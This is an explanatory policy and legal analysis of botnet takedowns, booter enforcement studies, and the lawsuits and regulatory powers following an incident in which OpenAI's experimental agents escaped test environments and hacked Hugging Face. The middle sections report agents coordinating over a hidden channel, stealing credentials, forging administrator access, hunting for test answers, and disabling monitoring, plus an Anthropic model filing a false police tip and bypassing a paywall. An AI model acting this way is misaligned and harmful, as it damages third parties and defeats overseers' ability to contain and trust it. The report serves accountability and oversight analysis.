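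The FBI asked internet providers to notify the owners of the computers it had cleaned. In its last application, the FBI asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, so people whose computers it cleaned in August may have waited more than four months to be told.

### Operations in 2026

Sality, a botnet that had infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years, had no central server to seize because its infected machines passed instructions to one another. In August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with police, cut the machines off from the operator by manipulating the lists they used to find each other. Kapko (2026) reports in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that CrowdStrike believes the operator cannot recover the network. The malware remains on the machines, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, is working with internet providers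 to find and repair them.

In November, US authorities announced that they had used warrants to remove Gootloader from more than 100 servers. They also seized US domain names. Gootloader gave ransomware gangs a way into victims' computers. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) puts the number of computers infected since 2018 at 25,000 or more, and the losses of 44 US ransomware victims at about $28.8 million. The servers were a sensible target because many were hacked websites that spread the infection, but removing Gootloader from them did not clean the computers it had already reached. It is too early to know whether either botnet will return.

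### How long police action reduces attacks

The best evidence on lasting effects comes from police action against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. A booter subscription may cost $10 to $20 a month. Researchers can count many of the attacks by running decoy servers that booters try to exploit.

Collier and colleagues published the first study of police action against booters in 2019. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and for growth of about 1% a week. Where attacks fell well below the predicted level, they looked for an event that might explain the drop and estimated its size:

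expected attacks = normal attacks × e^c.

For an FBI operation in December 2018, c was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, there were about 32% fewer attacks than normal. The last column of the table is each percentage multiplied by its duration, which gives the total reduction in weeks' worth of normal attacks.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
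| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| Mirai sentencing and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| FBI seizure of 15 domain names and three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

The largest total reduction came after HackForums, a hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. No court had ordered the closure, which followed a phone call from an FBI agent to the forum's owner. Customers then had more trouble finding a working booter or comparing services. The seizures of December 2018 had a similar effect on supply by closing two of the three largest booters at once.

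Taking down a single booter did much less. After police closed Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge because Dutch police had led the operation. Sentencing had no consistent effect. Other events were disrupting the market during the 40% fall in October 2018, and several other court cases were followed by no measurable drop. Collier (2021) likewise concluded that arresting and sentencing key figures had little lasting effect. Collier and colleagues identified drops in attacks before looking for events that might explain them, so some of the matches could be coincidences.

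The evidence on advertising is more convincing because it includes a comparison country. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Only users in the UK saw them. The upward trend in attacks on the UK flattened, from a slope of 3.2 the year before to −0.1, while the slope for the US rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in the UK resumed a few months after the adverts ended.

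A larger operation did not have a longer-lasting effect. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the seizure of 49 booter domain names in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. The first seizure took about half of all working booters offline. They applied a similar model to two years of data from two networks of decoy servers, a security company and the booters' own published totals. They also recorded visits to the seized sites.

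After the first round of seizures, attacks fell by 20–40% for at most about six weeks. The seizures may not have caused all of this drop, because attacks often fall around Christmas. The second round had no statistically significant effect. Of the 48 booters seized in the first round, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in the second round returned. The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, but new booters appeared. Two booters that together accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks had not been seized in either round.

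*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found only a temporary fall after the December 2018 operation. Vu and colleagues estimated that recovery took about six weeks, shorter than the ten weeks in the original study. The seizures did not remove the demand for attacks, and operators could replace a seized domain name cheaply. Vu and colleagues did find that forum users had become more worried about arrest and that some operators left the business, but total attacks still recovered.

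These results are only a rough guide to botnets, because a booter can reopen at a new address, while the operator of a dismantled botnet has to infect computers again or find someone who already controls infected ones. Emotet's operators did so in under ten months. There is no comparable measurement for Coreflood, Exchange or PlugX, where the authorities mostly counted the machines they reached, not how many were reinfected.

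### Changing computers without the owner's consent

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the Coreflood operation "an extremely sketchy action to take", according to Krebs on Security. Owners could at least opt out of that operation, and the FBI uninstalled software only with written permission. The FBI later deleted the web shells and PlugX without asking owners. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* stressed that the Exchange owners had not known about the removal or agreed to it.

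There is a strong case for removing malware without the owners' consent. People can't consent to the removal of software they don't know they have, and an infected computer may endanger others. Leaving the machine alone would not have preserved the owner's control over it, because the hackers already had access without permission. In the Exchange case, some web shells also remained after a month of warnings.

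A more serious worry is that a faulty command could damage thousands of computers at once. The FBI tested its commands before the Exchange and PlugX operations and told the courts that the commands did not affect legitimate files. The lack of complaints from Coreflood victims is also reassuring, but they were a small group who had agreed to the removal. Someone who learns of a deletion months later may never connect it with a fault that appeared on the day of the deletion.

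The legal authority for deletion is also debatable. Rule 41 allows agents to "seize or copy" information and does not mention deleting it. The PlugX warrant treated deletion as part of the seizure. Nobody represents the computers' owners when a judge considers a warrant application, so the judge has to rely largely on the FBI's account of the risks.

Limits on what agents may touch protect owners but leave repairs incomplete. The Exchange warrant did not allow the FBI to change how the servers worked, so agents could not install Microsoft's patch. Cleaning USB drives would have meant running new code on devices that held people's files. A court could let agents act without owners' consent only on the intruder's software, and let owners choose whether to accept a fuller repair, much as Coreflood's victims chose whether to have it uninstalled.

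## The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Unlike many botnets, these agents belonged to a known company, which had money and could shut the models down and lock their weights. A non-profit and California have since sued OpenAI to stop its agents from doing this again, and California also wants the company to pay. No ruling in either case appears to be public as of early December 2026.

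### The attack

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. It had relaxed its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on isolated test environments to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents got out onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

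Many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the non-profit's complaint as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents stole credentials, copied some private data and gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack the most severe activity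 of its kind that the company has found.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged activity inside its own network. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. The state's complaint says that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. On either account, OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

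OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of what was happening. They had the affected service rebuilt and resumed testing. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day the rebuild finished.

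OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other cases from the complaint, involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some of the agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

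Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and that Anthropic's model Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models, according to an October 2026 report in The Next Web.

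### What OpenAI did to its models

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work that used the family of experimental models behind most of the attack and locked their weights. Two days later, it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them.

This was close to the best case for reaching every copy, because only a few employees had ever used the main model. Even so, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family on 29 July, six days after locking the others. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model had also found material stored by earlier agents and used it to forge new administrator credentials. Shutting down only the first model would not have prevented this.

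OpenAI kept the weights, and it had a good reason to. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve everything related to the attack, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The drawback is that OpenAI can use the models again. According to its report, OpenAI allows this case by case, with network restrictions and monitoring.

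The company also announced more isolated test environments, less internet access, stricter alignment requirements during training and much more computing power for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It delayed some training of its most advanced models. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

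There is already some reason to doubt the monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Monitoring is a poor safeguard against agents that can disable it, though the disclosure doesn't show that agents attacked another outsider after July.

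### The two lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued first. It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. That act lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but Hugging Face has not joined the case. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice for violating another law. Private plaintiffs cannot obtain damages or civil penalties this way, which may be one reason LASST asks only for an injunction.

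A private plaintiff also has to show that it lost money or property. According to Constantin, LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association suing the insurer Aetna, provided the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit. OpenAI could still contest whether LASST's spending qualifies.

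Attorney General Rob Bonta does not need to show such a loss. In his complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a condition that endangers or interferes with the public. He also alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising secure test environments and constant oversight.

| | LASST | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Filed in San Francisco Superior Court | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
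| Legal basis | Computer crime law, through the Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law |
| Remedies sought | Injunction against unauthorised access by OpenAI and its agents | Abatement (removal of the danger), an injunction, disgorgement of profits and $2,500 per violation |
| OpenAI's reply | The suit is "completely without merit" | The suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified |

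OpenAI's reply to the state is a weak defence, because a company can create a nuisance even if its competitors do the same. It is a better argument about the remedy, since an order against OpenAI alone would leave the other labs free to test as they like. In a third, broader suit, four non-profits asked the same court on 12 November for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. A lawyer from LASST is among their counsel.

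### The bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST's complaint cites the law. Without such a rule, OpenAI might have argued that the agents' choices broke the link between its own conduct and the damage. If that argument succeeded, nobody would pay for the damage, because the agents own nothing.

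Under the law, a developer can still contest liability by arguing that its AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. This helps explain why the state emphasizes the warning signs in May and June. LASST may have a further difficulty, because the law refers to harm to the plaintiff and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. It would have to persuade the court that its own diverted resources count as harm.

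OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". AB 316 stops the company from using the lack of human direction as an excuse, but probably doesn't stop it from citing this to dispute what its staff knew. Their knowledge matters a great deal under the computer crime law.

### How large the penalty could be

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum of $2,500 for each violation but does not define the term. In a 1973 case about salesmen who misled people while selling encyclopaedias door to door, the California Supreme Court counted the people misled rather than the false statements. Courts have since used other units. One penalised the retailer Overstock for each day it advertised misleading price comparisons. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, Johnson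 & Johnson was penalised for each misleading communication, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million, at $1,250 per violation.

The table applies three of these approaches to OpenAI. It assumes that the court imposes the maximum penalty on both defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, for every violation. The last column uses revenue of $50 billion a year (roughly $95,000 a minute), about what The Wall Street Journal reported in late November.

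| What counts as a violation | Number | Total for both defendants | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | About 4 minutes |
| Each day of misleading statements, for one year | 365 | $1,825,000 | About 19 minutes |
| Each person misled | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | About 37 days |

The largest figure, $5 billion, is 12,500 times the smallest, $400,000. If OpenAI saved $10 million by testing its models without better containment, a $400,000 penalty would not satisfy the deterrence condition even if the company were certain to pay it. A $5 billion penalty would satisfy it if the chance of paying were more than 0.2%.

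Both extremes are doubtful. Some of the 80 or so losses of control may have harmed no outsider or broken no law, so the count by incident could be even lower. The million people are hypothetical, and the state would need evidence that they had encountered OpenAI's promises about testing. Most ChatGPT users have probably never read about OpenAI's test environments. Judges must also consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, how long it lasted and how much the defendant can afford. If the state wins, a figure between the two extremes seems more likely, and it could be far from both.

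The other financial remedies have no such per-violation limit. The state wants OpenAI to give up the profits from its allegedly risky practices, but it would have to identify those profits. OpenAI never sold the main model behind the attack, so any profit would have to come from what its research contributed to other products. Abatement can also be expensive. In 2019, after losing a public nuisance case in California, three companies agreed to pay $305 million to deal with lead paint in homes. It is less clear what OpenAI would pay to clean up, because the state is mainly worried about future attacks.

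### What an injunction would have to require

LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. The law already forbids this, so the request is close to the bare order to obey the law that Lemley and Casey warned about. Florida has asked for something broader in a separate case. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes a report that the state wants a temporary halt to development unless OpenAI uses "third-party approved safety guardrails". That would give someone outside the company a say, but a court would still have to decide who approves the guardrails and by what standard.

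A more useful order would deal with what went wrong in July. A judge could require OpenAI to:

- Run tests with reduced safeguards only in environments that have no connection, direct or indirect, to the internet. In July, the agents got out through an internal service that OpenAI had connected to the internet so that it could download software.
- Stop a test when an agent gets out, and restart only after an outside reviewer has confirmed the cause and the repair. OpenAI resumed testing within days of the incident on 5 July.
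- Send every report of unauthorised access to one named executive, so that a sighting by a research team reaches the people who handle security.
- Keep activity logs where agents cannot change them, and let an independent inspector read them.
- Tell the court and any affected organisation about a breach within a fixed time, such as 72 hours.

These duties are specific enough for a judge to tell whether OpenAI has carried them out, and an inspector could check most of them before anything went wrong. But OpenAI runs these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and a test without internet access may reveal less about what an agent could do in the real world. If a strict order led the company to test less, the public could be worse off. An order might also go out of date quickly, so the judge would need to allow for changes.

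One advantage of a bare prohibition over these detailed rules is that OpenAI could not comply with it on paper while its agents went on hacking people. The court could order both, using the prohibition to state the goal and the rules to make a violation less likely.

The fines for disobeying an injunction are small. Someone who intentionally violates one under the Unfair Competition Law faces a civil penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Another attack spread over three days might cost a defendant $18,000. If the court instead counted each of 700 agents as a violation, the penalty could reach $4.2 million. Only public authorities can collect this penalty, so LASST would need the state to enforce its injunction this way. LASST could ask the judge to hold OpenAI in contempt, but the ordinary fine for that is up to $1,000. The judge's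 ability to tighten the order would probably worry the company more, especially if the new terms restricted testing or training.

### How anyone would notice a breach

Hugging Face, a technology company able to investigate an intrusion, detected the July attack itself, but many victims would not. A volunteer-run wiki may never discover that an agent got in, and even an organisation that does may blame an ordinary criminal. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, but neither company appears to have linked the attack to OpenAI until they compared evidence on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's computers.

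OpenAI's monitoring is the other obvious way to detect a breach. It performed badly before the attack, since about eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access, on 26 May, and the shutdown in July. It has probably improved, because after the attack OpenAI reviewed its records with better monitors and found behaviour it had missed. Such a review can reveal a breach months later, as long as the company keeps its records and is willing to search them.

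An injunction makes that last condition harder to rely on. A company that faces penalties for every breach has a reason not to search its old logs too carefully, much as Cruise had a reason to say little about the pedestrian its car had dragged. The Attorney General already alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident. Boone quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. A court could reduce the incentive not to search by being more lenient about breaches the company promptly reports than about those an inspector or a victim discovers.

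### Proving intent when no person chose the act

California's computer crime law applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so LASST has to base its claim of knowledge on something else.

The agents' written reasoning is the most striking evidence. While preparing the attack, one agent wrote that it was using a leaked credential against an outside company and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." If a person had written that, it would be strong evidence of knowledge. But it would be a large step for a court to treat a model's text as the knowledge of the company that runs it. The text may also be an unreliable guide to what produced the agent's behaviour. Its best use in court may be to show what OpenAI could have discovered by reading it at the time.

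LASST can more easily argue that people at OpenAI knew enough. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. A company generally counts as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so what the team saw of the unauthorised internet access in late May matters even if it did not tell senior staff. The law also refers to causing access, which helps LASST because OpenAI built the agents, set the test and started it.

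The weakness in this argument is that OpenAI's staff could have known that agents were reaching the internet without knowing that they would break into someone else's computers. OpenAI will presumably say that this is what happened. LASST could reply by pointing to the earlier attack on RubyGems in May, but that would help only if OpenAI knew about it before July. LASST will probably lose on this point if the court requires knowledge of the particular intrusion, but it has a good case if running a test while knowing that agents were escaping and might misuse other people's systems is enough.

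A case over a second attack would be easier to prove. After July, OpenAI can hardly say it did not know its agents might hack outsiders, and an injunction would put that warning in writing. An intentional violation of the order would still be hard to prove if the company had taken reasonable precautions. Intent would be easier to prove if the order imposed specific duties, because a person decides whether to connect a test environment to the internet or restart a test without a review.

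The Attorney General has chosen claims that depend less on intent. He can show that OpenAI misled the public without proving that anyone planned an attack, because the Unfair Competition Law generally requires only that a statement was likely to deceive. The nuisance claim will probably depend on what danger OpenAI created and how much it knew about it. OpenAI's published reports already provide much of the evidence on both points, including the sightings in May and the decision to resume testing in July. Staff messages from before that decision could matter more, and the state says the company has not handed over nearly enough of them.

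## Powers to withdraw or block a general-purpose model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to withdraw it from the European market, and to fine a provider that refuses. A general-purpose model is one that can do many tasks, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. This power lets a regulator act on a risk before anyone is harmed, whereas the lawsuits against OpenAI began after its agents had done damage. By early December 2026, the Commission had not asked for a withdrawal. In the US, members of Congress had proposed bills that would let the federal government block a dangerous model, but none had become law.

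### The European procedure

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and prefers to start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* names "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with a provider about how it assesses and reduces risks, as the first choice. If these are not enough, the EU's AI Act provides formal powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as a sequence:

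- Article 91 lets the AI Office demand information, such as technical documentation and summaries of the training data.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if the documents leave doubts, or if its panel of outside scientists warns of a systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a large scale.
- Article 93 lets the Commission request changes, up to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
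- Article 101 lets it fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed procedure for evaluations, the Commission can demand a model's weights and access to the computers that host it. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did. This is sensible because a company that knew the tests could train its model to pass them.

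The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request the withdrawal or recall of a model if the request is necessary and appropriate. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the article does not set this condition for a withdrawal or recall. A provider can avoid a request by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

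Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission must decide within five years of the conduct, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### What happens if a provider refuses

A provider can be fined just for refusing a regulator's request. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor warns companies that this includes withholding information or access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for withholding either one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 as the EU adopted it in 2024 sets a single maximum, which also applies to a provider that ignores a request to withdraw its model.

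A provider could lose less by paying the fine than by withdrawing its model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a year's revenue. If a provider earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and would lose all of that by withdrawing, about 55 days of EU sales would equal the fine. The Commission could presumably fine it again for continuing to refuse, but each fine would take time. Open defiance still seems unlikely from a large company, which will want to sell its next model in Europe too.

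The Commission can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. It can then order interim measures before opening a case, including keeping a model off the market. Article 93, by contrast, refers only to requests.

### What recall and withdrawal mean for a model

The Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems, and Article 93 applies both terms to models without redefining them. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. For cars, withdrawal would stop the sale of those still in showrooms, and recall would apply to those already on the road.

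For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are almost the same. The provider could withdraw the model by refusing new European customers and recall it by cutting off existing ones, and it could do both from its own computers within hours. But it would still have the weights, so it could keep using the model internally and selling it outside the EU. Some Europeans would probably still reach the model by connecting through another country. A recall under the AI Act is therefore much weaker than a model deletion order.

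The provider of an open-weight model can take down its own download page and ask other sites to remove their copies. It cannot retrieve copies that others have already saved, as Microsoft found after publishing WizardLM 2 for only a few hours. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a provider that made a serious effort to retrieve the model might comply in full while thousands of copies stayed in use. The Commission's best chance to stop an open-weight model is to issue an interim order before the weights are public, which would require knowing about the danger in advance.

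### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

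In October the inquiry turned to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

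Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The case is therefore at the Article 91 stage, and the Commission would still have to issue preliminary findings and give each company a chance to respond before imposing a fine.

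### Whether the research exemption covers harm during testing

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers doubt the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and the company had never sold the main model behind the attack. Exempting tests also makes some sense as policy, because the risk of a fine could lead developers to test less, as could a strict injunction.

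The Commission's most promising argument concerns the duty to assess risk. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act offers some support for this, because Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, which suggests that the Act covers some activity before release.

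A second argument is that Article 2 does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and the agents reached real computers. The Act's definition weakens this argument, because it describes such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside the test environment.

The answer may also differ between models, because a company can hardly claim to be testing a model before release if it already sells it. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. This suggests OpenAI thought the Act might apply, though a cautious company might report an incident even if it thought otherwise.

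The Commission seems to have the better argument on risk assessment, but winning it would not make withdrawal useful, because there is nothing to withdraw if a company has never put the model on the market. A fine or binding commitments about how the company isolates its tests would be more suitable.

### The American proposals

Three bills in Congress would each set up a regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a fourth plan in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

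| Proposal | Who could block | On what finding | At what stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The federal government | The model is dangerous, though there would be no binding federal safety standards to measure it against | By intervention, with no general licence to release |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The federal government, by withholding approval | The model has not earned approval | Before release |
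| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous; for an emergency order, the danger is serious and immediate | Before release, with emergency orders to halt a model |
| Amodei's plan | The federal government | The training is too risky | Before or during training |

The bills also differ in who does the testing. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would rely on independent organisations. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a licence that applied only to public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

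The FRONTIER Act targets very large harms. The July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under that definition, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would matter mainly as evidence that the model might do something much worse. A November revision added a category for AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

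The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan would also regulate how quickly AI advances. The bill would let a federal body limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. His proposal is considerably tougher than a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was.

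The penalties are less clear than the powers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists civil penalties for violating the SAFE AI Act but gives no amounts, and Hashim and colleagues give none for the other two bills. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which could cost far more than a modest fine. The most immediate sanction in all four proposals would be the block itself, since a company earns nothing from a model it cannot release.

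Timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would lack most of the testing meant to inform that decision.

The US government may already have blocked models without any of these laws. Rep. Lieu's office said in a press release that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The office gave this as a reason to pass a bill that would require AI systems to have a kill switch, so it may have simplified what happened. But Hashim and colleagues also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

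### Whether blocking powers protect large companies

A common objection is that only rich companies can afford to meet a licensing authority's requirements, so the rules protect them from competitors. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Amodei runs one of the companies that would benefit from having fewer new competitors.

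The usual reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, explains that only developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly independent audit. The office of Rep. Obernolte, who co-led that version, said it would let smaller innovators focus on building technology.

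The reply is convincing for start-ups but less so for a company just above the threshold. If audits and tests cost $10 million a year, a developer that spends $1 billion over three years would pay about 3% of its yearly budget, while one that spends $10 billion a year would pay 0.1%. Even so, 3% is unlikely to keep the smaller company out of the market.

Delay under a licensing system could especially hurt a new company, which waits for approval while its competitors keep selling models that are already approved. Amodei's waiting period would probably have the opposite effect, because it would first delay whichever company had built the strongest model.

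The European fine is also harder on small providers. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover. A provider with a turnover of €30 million could in principle be fined half its turnover, although the Commission can choose a smaller fine.

### Whether an unused power can deter

A threat by the Commission to withdraw a popular model is hard to believe because withdrawal would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. European hospitals, software companies and public offices would lose the services they had built on the model. A provider can foresee that the Commission will hesitate, and it may feel safer the more customers it has.

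In the deterrence condition, withdrawal has a large S (the size of the sanction) and a small p (its probability). A provider with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose $5 billion in sales if its model were withdrawn there for six months, while the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If managers put the chance of withdrawal at 1% and the chance of the full fine at 10%, the expected cost is $50 million for withdrawal and $150 million for the fine. The fine therefore deters three times as much, despite being smaller, because managers think it is more likely.

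The Commission can make its threat to withdraw a model more credible by reducing the disruption to customers. It could give them a few months' notice when the danger is not urgent, or restrict only one function, such as the ability to run code on other computers. The provider could also restore an older version, as OpenAI did within days when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Blocking a model before release is even less disruptive, since no customer depends on it yet. The provider has already paid for the training, so most of the loss falls on the company that took the risk.

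Credibility also depends on staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. Christoph cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, many of the Act's strictest duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories, including three policy organisations and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

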